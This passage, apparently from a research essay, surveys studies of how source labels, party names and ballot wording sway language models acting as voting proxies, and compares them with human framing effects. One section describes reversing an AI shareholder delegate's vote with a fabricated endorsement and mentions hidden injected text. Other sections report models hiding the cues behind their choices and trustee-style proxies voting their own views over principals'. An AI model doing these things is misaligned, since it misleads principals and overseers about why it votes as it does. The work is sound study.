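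Experiments on factual questions suggest that deferring to a source is distinct from agreeing with a user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reached this conclusion after attributing the same wrong answer to a verified expert source in one version and to a user who claimed expertise in the other. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models solving arithmetic problems adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a software tool than when it came from the user, even though they had no proof that a tool had produced it. A proxy that reads only the ballot text can't verify an endorsement either, and someone submitting a shareholder proposal could invent one.

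### The same statement from different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether attributing a statement to a source changes how much a model agrees with it. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each write 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. The prompt either named no source or attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

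When the statements had no named source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. Attributing them to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, the only Chinese model, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. On that topic, it fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2, 2.6 in o3-mini and 4.5 in Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

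One of Grok 2's statements was in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state. DeepSeek Reasoner gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason in its output was that a Chinese author should accept the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a similar statement 50% with no source and 0% when the researchers attributed it to DeepSeek. Grok 2 rated a proposal for universal, publicly funded health care at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale chose these cases as illustrations, and the average effects are far smaller.

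They suggest that the models infer what a person from the named country would be expected to think and then judge the statement by that view. If so, when a ballot names a sponsor, a proxy might mistakenly judge whether the measure suits the sponsor rather than the principal.

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) thinks the model in the Taiwan case was judging whether the source and the position fit together. If so, a surprising pairing could change a rating whatever the author's nationality. He summarises his preregistered study of 2,976 ratings of arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 out of 1 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument 0.74 from CODEPINK and 0.72 from College Republicans. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have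 lowered the ratings of both arguments when they came from that group.

Loi calls fit a supported explanation but not an isolated mechanism, because his sources also differed in familiarity and expertise. A surprising source doesn't always lower a rating, either. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt at 0.65 with no named politician. The rating fell to 0.60 under the name of a Social Democratic leader, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. In another conversation, the model raised an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. It reasoned that if even he had changed his mind, the economic case must be serious. (Lindner had not changed his mind. The attribution was part of the test.)

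A drafter may find an unexpected sponsor harder to exploit than a loaded term, because the sponsor's name could lose votes on one measure and win them on another. Loi argues that the source of a claim is legitimate evidence when a reader can't check the claim directly, especially if the speaker gives something up by making it. A proxy voting on a ballot measure can usually check, because the legal text is public.

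Models also associate party names with good or bad qualities. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*, asked six models which of two sentences was more plausible when the sentences differed only in the party or leader they named. The models attached positive descriptions to the Democrats 600 times and to the Republicans 48 times. They attached negative descriptions to the Democrats 43 times and to the Republicans 580 times. These counts exaggerate the strength of the preference, since a model that leans only slightly towards one party can choose it every time. The sentences also described traits such as honesty, not policies.

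*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models label 200 statements from Austrian politics, such as one promising a "modern and objective immigration policy", with no party name and with each of four parties' names. The party name changed the sentiment that models assigned to the same statement, according to the summary by Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* When a model acts as a proxy for a Republican, its own reaction to her party's name might therefore affect the vote.

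### Personas reading party leaders

In the test closest to a proxy's task, Yeste and colleagues examined whether personas respond to who is speaking as well as to what is said. They knew of no earlier experiment on this question. They collected 1,075 posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right). After replacing the leaders' and parties' names in the posts with placeholders, they had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, read every post as 300 different people, once with no author named and once under each leader's name.

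Each persona had a biography and a set of moral or cultural values, but no party or ideology. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each persona to place itself on a left-to-right scale, which they used only to sort the results. They scored support for a post as 1, a neutral answer as 0 and rejection as −1. The table shows how much each name changed the average score.

| Named author | Left personas | Centre personas | Right personas | All |
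|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | −0.047 | −0.123 | −0.129 | −0.100 |
| Feijóo | −0.116 | −0.121 | −0.049 | −0.100 |
| Abascal | −0.288 | −0.195 | −0.072 | −0.191 |

The personas reacted along political lines even though nobody had told the model their politics. A rival leader's name lowered their support for a post much more than their own leader's name raised it. Left personas supported posts about the economy slightly more under Sánchez's name (+0.040), but on corruption every leader's name lowered support in every group, including the leader's own.

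Between 65% and 70% of answers stayed in the same category when a name appeared. With no author named, about half of the answers supported the post and a quarter rejected it. With Abascal's name, 40% supported it and 34% rejected it. If only the answers that took a side counted as votes, support would fall from about two-thirds to 54%.

The content of the posts had a larger effect than the names. With no author shown, the average score was 0.47 for posts Sánchez wrote and −0.35 for Abascal's. Some of that difference may be due to the model recognising the authors.

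If ballot measures worked the same way, naming a measure's sponsor would lose more votes among the sponsor's rivals than it gained among allies, so labels could change the result even in an electorate divided equally between the parties. Opponents of the measure would want the sponsor's name on the ballot, and supporters would want it left off.

A drafter who uses only truthful names would probably gain less from this than the averages suggest. Every post appeared under all three names, so some pairings were implausible, such as an opposition leader speaking for the government. The penalty was between 0.07 and 0.09 when the name was the true author's, and 0.15 or 0.23 when the pairing was implausible, depending on the type of persona. Yeste and colleagues caution that these groups contain different posts, but the pattern resembles the one Loi found. A politician's name on a post may also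 provoke a stronger reaction than a sponsor's name on a measure, since readers of a post are partly judging the politician.

The model's information about the parties was also out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared the personas' ranking of the leaders with monthly surveys of Spanish voters. In all 23 surveys up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, respondents on the left, in the centre and on the right ranked the leaders as the corresponding personas did. Since January 2025, respondents on the right have agreed with the personas in only 4 of 20 surveys, because Abascal has caught up with Feijóo or overtaken him. A proxy built on this model could therefore vote for a right-wing Spaniard in 2026 based on which leader right-wing voters preferred in 2024.

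*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* assigned each persona a party and had it vote on real proposals after reading a speech from each political group. The speeches contain arguments as well as the groups' positions, so the results don't isolate the effect of party labels.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, used real policies and party endorsements but gave the models no persona in the main tests. They put ten models through four experiments that other researchers had run on 8,558 people. In one of these, on tax cuts and a bill called the Student Success Act, party endorsements had affected people's support. For the seven models that answered often enough, average support across the versions of that experiment barely correlated with that of Democratic respondents (Kendall's τ from −0.02 to 0.22,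 none statistically significant).

This weak match shows only that the models' answers didn't rise and fall with people's. The endorsements may still have affected the models. A model without a persona also has no party to follow. To measure an endorsement's effect on a proxy, researchers would have to give Pate and colleagues' policies to personas with known parties and vary only the endorser.

### The principal's own label

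Labels on the principal also affect models' answers, sometimes very strongly. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, described earlier, models' answers shifted much further when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican than a progressive Democrat. The entire Republican cue was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On a measure that compares a model's answers with the full spread of each party's answers, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

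A politically neutral introduction had little effect. When the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI, the share of questions on which each model was closer to Democrats changed by at most five points. When the askers claimed to be researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a liberal one, the same lopsided pattern appeared in a weaker form. Models can evidently infer politics from an organisation's name even when no party is mentioned.

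Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models already assume a left-leaning asker. They report that models which initially leaned further left also moved further right under the Republican cue, with a correlation of 0.80, but with only six models this falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The models' answers about the asker are better evidence. Without a party cue, they said the asker wanted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This rose only to 87% with the Democratic cue but fell to 19% with the Republican one.

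This shift would suit a Republican who wants her proxy to vote as most Republicans do. The risk is greater for a conservative who has never mentioned her politics. With no cue, the models answered more like Democrats, so her proxy might tend to vote as a Democrat's would. However, the experiment asked for the models' own views, and they might lean differently when told to vote on someone's behalf.

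A principal can reveal her politics without naming a party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) entered opinions typical of one US party or the other into ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adapted its answers to the politics it inferred. With no opinions entered, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

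The same thing could happen to the woman in Maryland. Her views on school funding and income tax might lead her proxy to treat her as a Democrat. If the proxy was then told that Democrats had sponsored Question 3, it could vote yes based only on the two party labels.

Labels may matter most when the text gives a partisan reader little else to react to. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), left-leaning and right-leaning personas endorsed tweets about equally when the tweets contained no persuasion techniques, but diverged sharply when they did. A plainly worded amendment resembles the tweets without persuasion techniques, so a proxy given only its principal's party might vote much the same way for a Democrat as for a Republican until a sponsor's name appeared. This is a guess, because the experiment did not vary the speaker.

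### Labels that the explanation leaves out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether models mention the labels that sway them. If they do, a principal could catch such a vote by reading the proxy's reasons. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text's date or author and then swapped the sentences.

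GPT-4o chose the first of the two factual answers 72% of the time when the prompt dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. It also favored experts over unknown sources, choosing the first answer 62% of the time when the prompt credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% when the sources were swapped. Gemini was less sensitive to dates, but it chose the first of the two stories 83% of the time when the prompt credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% when the authors were swapped. Some of the other shifts were only three or four points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

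Not one of the reasons mentioned a label. The models justified their choices by the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text.

The study's design made the models unlikely to mention cues such as a date. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the models may have been justifying a decision already made. It also told them to judge on quality, which discouraged them from citing a date. A proxy that reasons before it votes might mention such cues more often, but Marioriyad and colleagues cite research in which reasoning models followed a hint in the prompt and rarely mentioned it.

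DeepSeek Reasoner, by contrast, cited the author's nationality when it rejected the Taiwan statement, and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed whether a politician would hold the view. A model may be more likely to mention a label when it can present it as relevant. An explanation that mentions the sponsor therefore suggests that the sponsor may have mattered, but the lack of a mention is not evidence that the sponsor made no difference.

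Suppose the proxy in the flood-defence example votes no and explains that its principal may worry about public debt. She can't tell from this whether it would have raised the same worry if the measure had carried the Democrat's name. To find out, she would need to rerun the vote on the same text with the other sponsor or with none. Hiding the label from the proxy would remove the label's influence, but the proxy would also lose anything useful it could learn from the label about the measure.

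### People more biased than models

Source labels don't always sway models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed news comments to 505 people in the United States. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. Depending on the group, the comments either had no author label or were labelled as written by a human, an AI or some combination of the two. Participants rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

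On average, people rated the fallacious comments at 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI and 3.35 when it named a human. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

However, the labels weren't political, and the researchers deliberately chose neutral topics. Their result shows that models can disregard who wrote an argument when they assess its logic, but not that a model would disregard party when predicting a party member's vote.

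Newer models may also be steadier. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) included a view on moral questions in the prompt and varied whom it was attributed to. GPT-4o committed to the view 81% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own past judgement, and 11% of the time when the prompt presented it neutrally. Such differences were much smaller in five newer models. But in Loi's study, the pairing of source and argument hardly affected GPT-4o and strongly affected the much newer GPT-6 Sol, so a proxy's developer can't assume that a newer model will be steadier.

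The effect of labels also seems to depend on the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both the fallacy study and *The Silent Judge*. Authorship labels had no clear effect on its ratings in the fallacy study. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and colleagues labelled texts as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown source. The labels shifted the model's choices between factual answers by only 3 to 6 points, but its choices between stories by up to 22 points. Whether an argument is fallacious doesn't depend on who wrote it, but there is no equally definite test of which story is better. An inferring proxy's task is closer to judging the stories, because neither the ballot text nor the principal's record contains the answer.

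## Do human voters shift in the same way, and should a proxy copy them?

An endorsement can weaken the effect of ballot wording on human voters, as the political scientist Craig Burnett and a co-author found in a survey experiment published in 2015. In the summer of 2010, they asked 6,101 people across the United States how they would vote on two measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding of abortions. Each person read one of two descriptions of each measure, chosen at random, and some also saw endorsements from prominent interest groups.

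The description changed people's votes, though the effect was much smaller among people who saw the endorsements. In *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, Burnett told The Daily Signal that he and his co-author had chosen issues on which most voters should not have been open to persuasion, and that "simple changes to the text had significant impacts".

In a smaller experiment in 2012, participants saw a link to the full legal text just below the ballot summary, and only 6% clicked on it. A proxy can easily read the full text of every measure, but it is less clear whether it should, because a proxy that studies the law may vote differently from a principal who would have read only the title.

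### How wording affects human voters

In the 1970s the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated an older experiment on public speeches against democracy. More people said the United States should "not allow" such speeches than said it should "forbid" them. The two answers amount to the same policy, but "forbid" seems to sound harsher.

Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), a blog, applied this finding to California's Proposition 8, which barred same-sex couples from marrying. It predicted that voters would be less willing to ban such marriages than to define marriage as the union of a man and a woman. It then reported a Field Poll in which the wording made a difference, mainly among the 30% of likely voters who didn't already know about the measure.

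A later experiment by Hastings and Cann gave people one of two titles for a measure of this kind. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 39% voted in favour when the title was "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% when it was "Protect Marriage". Participants could also abstain, as in a real election.

Other experiments have varied what the ballot presents as existing law. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017) tested this with five policies on minority rights and found that it changed the share voting for a measure by 5 to 8 percentage points. The effect was largest among the least informed people.

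In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson and Warshaw (2023) concluded that status quo bias probably explains part of the gap between opinion polls and ballot results, but that it doesn't always work in the expected direction. They compared an ordinary poll question, a question that drew attention to the status quo, and the language of a ballot initiative on Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks on gun buyers and marijuana reform.

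People also seem to give extra weight to the parts of a measure they dislike. *All or Nothing* (2026), a preprint, tested how people combine their views of several provisions into one vote, using three real measures from the 2022 midterms. It randomly varied how the survey asked for people's support. The negativity bias it found was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue. A drafter might therefore reduce support for such a measure by listing every provision, or increase it by describing the measure as a whole.

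All of these were surveys. In a real election, everyone normally reads the same wording, but that wasn't true in California's 2010 general election. A court had ordered changes to the ballot language of two propositions, and Fresno County accidentally kept the old wording while the rest of the state used the new.

*Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) used this mistake to estimate the effect of the wording. Proposition 22, on the division of tax revenue between state and local government, received little attention, and the wording affected its vote. Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law, drew a vigorous campaign, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Fresno County is not a random sample of the state, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers accounted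 for its politics. But the result agrees with Burnett's experiment, in which the ballot text mattered less when people had information from outside it.

In these studies, wording most affected people who knew little about the measure. More information helps these voters because they can compare the measure with their own values. An inferring proxy has little record of those values, so the same information will help it less.

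### How order affects human voters

California has randomised the order of candidates for statewide office since 1975, which makes each election an experiment. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, analysed the elections from 1978 to 2002. They found that in general elections, being listed first helped minor-party candidates but had no detectable benefit for major-party candidates. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, being first helped candidates generally. Voters apparently relied more on order when party labels could not guide them.

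The order of candidates on a ballot can decide a local election. *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects* examined California local elections in which voters filled several seats at once. In more than 5% of these elections, the candidate listed first won office because of that position.

These results concern lists of names, and a yes/no measure gives the voter more information. They still suggest that human voters show order effects similar to those seen in language models.

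The position of a whole measure on the ballot seems to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. Across 240 Texas propositions from 1986 to 2015, the correlation between a measure's position and its approval rate was −0.01. Data on 242 California propositions also showed no robust effect after controlling for pre-election opinion.

However, Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, found that voters tire as they make more decisions, becoming more likely to abstain or to use a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo. They compared the same contest at different ballot positions, which varied because some voters had more local contests to decide first. This comparison is better suited to detecting a small effect than the Texas correlation, which compares different measures. The Texas elections also usually had no major candidate races, so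 voters had fewer decisions to make before they reached the propositions.

Question order caused different errors in Kang's small model than in human voters. Fatigue makes voters abstain or vote to leave things as they are, while the model sometimes reversed a nearly certain answer in either direction.

### People and models given the same questions

In early tests, which included the "forbid" and "allow" wordings, Tjuatja and colleagues found that models generally did not reproduce the human pattern of biases. A proxy that reacted to wording as people do would at least make its principal's mistakes.

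*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans on the same survey. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how strongly they would support affordable housing two miles from their home and an eighth of a mile from it, and said how they would vote on it in a referendum. The nearer site came first in half of the design and second in the other half. Each model answered in about 720 sessions, as a renter or owner with a stated party.

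People's support fell when the housing was closer, by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B reproduced this difference well, at 0.242 points. But swapping the order of the two sites changed the model's result by 0.367 points, more than the difference it was supposed to reproduce. The corresponding change among people was about 0.04 points and could easily have been chance.

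A rough calculation from Cai and colleagues' published margins of error suggests that Qwen was more sensitive to order than people were, since the gap of about 0.33 points is larger than the combined uncertainty of roughly 0.24. They did not test this directly. For Gemma 3 and Mistral, which shifted by 0.100 and 0.163 points, the same calculation would not show a clear difference from people. All eight models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

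The models' answers also varied much less than those of the people they were meant to represent. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave identical answers in at least half of the 27 combinations of party, housing status and question, whereas human renters of the same party disagreed with one another. A new ballot title that changes the votes of one in ten Democratic renters might therefore change the votes of nearly all their proxies or none of them.

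### Digital twins

The housing study gave its models only each person's party and whether they rented or owned their home. A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's earlier answers. It contains far more information and is the closest thing researchers have to a well-informed proxy.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building such twins. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions. The questions covered personality, finances, reasoning and demographics, and included classic experiments on judgement. The researchers gave most of the answers to a model and had it predict the rest. In a fourth session, participants answered the held-out questions again so the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

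Toubia and colleagues score an answer by how close it is to the person's original answer. The twins scored 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people scored when they answered a second time. Random guessing scored 59.2%, so the twins covered a little more than half of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency.

The held-out experiments show how the twins differ from people. Ten of the experiments that gave different people different versions of a question produced the classic effect in humans. The twins reproduced six of these in full. One was the choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, described as gains or losses. The failures included:

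- **Outcome bias.** People judged a surgeon's decision to operate more favourably when the patient survived than when he died, even though the operation that succeeded was the riskier one. The twins approved of the decision either way.
- **Sunk cost.** People let money they had already spent influence later purchases. The twins shifted in the opposite direction.
- **Anchoring.** An arbitrary number moved people's estimates of the height of the tallest redwood and of the number of African countries in the United Nations. It moved the twins' estimates of the redwood, but 98.8% of them simply gave the correct number of countries.
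- **The Allais problem.** People's choices between lotteries changed across two forms of the problem in a way that violates a standard axiom of rational choice. The twins chose the safer lottery every time.

The twins also lacked a human preference for inaction. Toubia and colleagues asked whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing them to avoid a flu with a 10% chance of killing those who caught it. About 45% of people refused, compared with 4% of their twins. This looks like the opposite of the result in *OMIT the Action*, where models often preferred doing nothing. The topic may explain the difference, because developers train models to favour vaccination, and a model's view of a particular subject could outweigh its general tendency towards inaction.

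The same tendency appeared in politics. About 45% of the people supported more deportations, but 74.1% of the twins opposed them.

Some of these famous experiments may have been in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore ran 19 further studies, many with new material, on participants from the same dataset. Their digital twins strongly preferred the preselected option in a classic version of the default-effect experiment, but showed no such preference in a new version. A developer who tested a proxy on well-known wording experiments could wrongly conclude that it would shift as people do on a new ballot.

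The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as a person's willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The table shows how well the model's answers matched those of the person it represented when it had different amounts of information about that person. The 14 demographic facts include party and ideology.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
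| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographic facts alone. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the model can tell who would score higher than whom, but a correlation of 0.2 is still low. If half of the people and half of the twins voted yes on a measure, a correlation of 0.2 would mean that twins voted as their humans did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations in politics than in other areas. The newer models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

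On average, a twin's answers were closer to the answers the same model gave with no information about anyone than to the answers of the person it represented. The twins were also more willing than their humans to pay taxes for health care and more supportive of government regulation of fees, and in several studies they were better informed and more rational. They were less accurate for people with less education or income and for those with stronger political views.

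Correlations were also lower when different participants had read different versions of a question, which matters for a voting proxy. If a twin's answer comes mostly from the underlying model, its reaction to a loaded title probably will too. The twin would then respond in much the same way whether its principal is easily swayed by the phrase "protect marriage" or immune to it.

### Two standards for a faithful vote

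If a change in wording would affect a principal's own vote, it is not obvious whether it should also affect her proxy's. There are two plausible standards for a faithful vote.

Under the imitation standard, a proxy should vote as its principal would have voted on reading this ballot, including any effect the wording would have had on her. Under the reflection standard, it should vote as she would after thinking the measure over with the relevant facts in front of her, so two ballots that describe the same measure must get the same vote.

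In Hastings and Cann's comparison of two ballot titles, the share in favour was about 12 points higher with "Protect Marriage" than with "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry". If the two groups were alike, at least about 12% of them would have voted for the measure under one title but not under the other. A proxy's principal could be one of these people.

If her proxy imitates her, it should vote yes on "Protect Marriage" and no on "Eliminate the Right". Proxies that imitated every voter perfectly would reproduce the whole 12-point gap, so the official who chose the title would have the same power over them as over the voters. If the proxy follows the reflection standard, it must cast the same vote under both titles, but consistency doesn't determine which vote that is.

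The proxy would have to base its vote on her values and on what the measure does, which is to stop same-sex couples from marrying. It should vote no if she has said that the state should treat gay and straight couples alike, and yes if she has said that marriage is between a man and a woman. If she has said neither, the reflection standard gives an answer in principle, but the proxy has no good way to find it.

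The case for copying human voters starts with the voter's right to decide. Elections count people's votes even if more study would have changed them, so a proxy that corrects her is substituting someone else's judgement. She may also be responding to relevant information in the wording. From "Eliminate the Right", a reader can learn that same-sex couples can already marry, and a proxy that ignored the title altogether would discard that fact.

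Imitation is harder to test than it looks, even though researchers can compare the proxy's vote with actual behaviour. They can observe how a principal votes after reading one ballot title, but not how she would have voted had she read the other title first. They can therefore check imitation of wording effects only on average across many people. People also change their answers to identical questions, as the fourth session of Twin-2K-500 showed.

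It is also unclear whether the proxy should imitate the principal as she would be before or after hearing the campaign. On a prominent measure, she would have seen weeks of advertisements and arguments before voting. Binder and colleagues found that wording had less effect on such a measure, so a proxy that reacts to the title alone is copying a voter who hasn't heard the campaign. To imitate the principal faithfully, the proxy would have to account for the campaign's effect on her, and a developer would have to guess which parts of it she would have seen.

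The case for reflection is strongest when the principal would disown an influence on her vote if someone pointed it out. Hardly anyone would instruct a proxy to favour whichever answer comes first, or to choose the status quo more often towards the end of a long ballot because voters get tired. People also ignore things that many of them would say they care about. In an experiment, Pearson-Merkowitz and her co-authors found that support for hypothetical bond measures did not respond to the amount the government would borrow. A proxy that imitated voters would have to ignore the amount too, even if its principal prided herself on being careful with public money.

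Reflection is a vulnerable standard because somebody has to decide what counts as reflection. If a principal spent a week thinking about the marriage measure, she might change her mind or become more certain of a view that the model's developer dislikes. The proxy can't observe that week, so it has to simulate it.

Lengthy reasoning by a model is also not the same as reflection by its principal. When Cai and colleagues asked three models to give reasons before choosing, between 21% and 35% of the answers differed from those the models gave when they simply chose, even though their principals had done no further thinking.

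### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice for human representatives, who can act as delegates and vote as their constituents would, or act as trustees and vote for what they judge best for their constituents. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, gave both roles to language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional American voters. Four models then voted on their behalf on contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on policies where experts largely agree, such as adding fluoride to water.

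As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if they voted yes and if they voted no, and voted for the higher total. In one version it gave a separate estimate for each of the next six five-year periods, which the researchers added up with a weight α between 0 and 1:

total for "yes" = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

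Here *u*₀ is the estimate for the first five years and *u*₅ the estimate for the last. The distant future counts almost as much as the present when α is near 1, and very little when α is small. Suppose a model rates "yes" at 40, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 70 over the six periods and "no" at 50 throughout. With an α of 0.5, the totals are 90 and 98, so the trustee votes no. With an α of 1 and the same biography, policy and estimates, the totals are 335 and 300, so it votes yes.

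Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter, to see what explained the difference between the two roles. On the contested policies, these default views tended to be liberal. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default view for 57% of the fictional voters when it acted as a delegate, and for 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 63% to 83%.

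The change was very uneven. The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's own view, averaged over the four models.

| Fictional voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

An instruction that a Republican might never see would thus have switched her proxy from usually opposing the model's view to usually voting for it, without any change to the wording of the policy.

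Fulay and colleagues also point to a benefit of the trustee instruction. It raised average support for restricting carbon emissions from 75% under the delegate instruction to nearly 100%, which brought the votes closer to expert opinion. But the models' own views matched expert opinion on all of these policies, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the trustee was following the evidence or the model's default view. On immigration, where experts have no such consensus, they report that support for increasing it rose from 59% to 92%.

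Wording still affected votes under the trustee instruction. Each policy also appeared in a version that reversed the meaning of "yes", and GPT-4o-mini's support for tariffs and genetically modified food varied with the phrasing. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable estimates.

These voters were fictional, so no real person's vote or interests could settle which role served them better. The trustee role also differs from the reflection standard. A trustee votes for what the model judges to be good for the principal, while a proxy following the reflection standard votes as she would after reflecting on her own values. A committed environmentalist might vote for a tax that would make her poorer, and a trustee concerned with her finances could vote against it. The experiment therefore doesn't test reflection, but it is a warning about it, because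 when a proxy has to go beyond the principal's record, the model's own views are the easiest thing to draw on.

A proxy can partly combine the two standards by reading the legal text and both marriage titles, then predicting, as a delegate would, how its principal would vote if she had read them too. The drafter could no longer gain by mentioning one true fact and omitting another, and the model would not be told to decide what is good for her. It would still have to guess when it had little information about her views. But researchers could check these predictions, unlike predictions of a vote after ideal reflection, by giving real people the same material, asking them to vote, and comparing their answers with their proxies'.

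## How far could a drafter move the result?

Nobody appears to have measured how many votes a drafter could win from well-informed proxies by rewording a public ballot measure. The closest test is Andrew Hall's experiment with AI delegates, which used shareholder proposals, the measures that a company's investors vote on. Any other estimate has to combine arithmetic with results from related tasks, such as shopping, where sellers can write descriptions for AI buyers.

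### Hall's shareholder delegates

Hall built two delegates, which he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. For the first, he worked with Claude to write a statement of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and scepticism of concentrated power. When he gave the delegate a proposal that Microsoft report on the human rights risks of its AI systems, it recommended a no vote, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. Text hidden in a proposal and addressed to the AI can sometimes reverse such a recommendation, but that is an attack on the software, not an effect of ballot wording.

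The second delegate imitated ISS, one of two dominant firms that advise large investors on how to vote. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and gave it 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. He then reworded proposals. The baseline AI was "quite persuaded" by a variety of new versions, while the one with ISS's principles was "much less persuadable".

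Hall did reverse one of the delegate's recommendations. The proposal asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity, equity and inclusion efforts. ISS had opposed it, and at first the delegate did too, on the grounds that it strayed from oversight into running the company. Hall added a section, presented as an "evaluation framework", which said that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major asset managers had publicly supported the ideas. The delegate then recommended voting for the proposal.

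Hall made up that support, so the addition was a false endorsement and went well beyond neutral rewording. He concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal, and on a public ballot a judge could strike it out. A true endorsement would be harder to object to, but he didn't test one.

Hall's post doesn't include how many rewordings he tried or how many recommendations changed, so we can't calculate a reversal rate from it. He was also looking for a version that worked, and one success after an unknown number of attempts proves only that a reversal is possible. According to Gilson's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), Hall's lab releases a new piece of research every week, and he sees this fast work as a complement to slower research that others evaluate closely.

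The contrast between the baseline AI and the ISS delegate is more useful than the Disney case, though neither includes numbers. It fits the earlier finding that wording has less effect on a model with a strong stance. ISS's principles may have given the delegate a firmer view of each proposal, or they may have specified which parts of the text to disregard. If the first explanation is right, a principal's stated views protect her from the effects of wording only on the measures they cover, and a proxy that has to infer her vote is working outside that set.

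### From a shift in wording to a shift in votes

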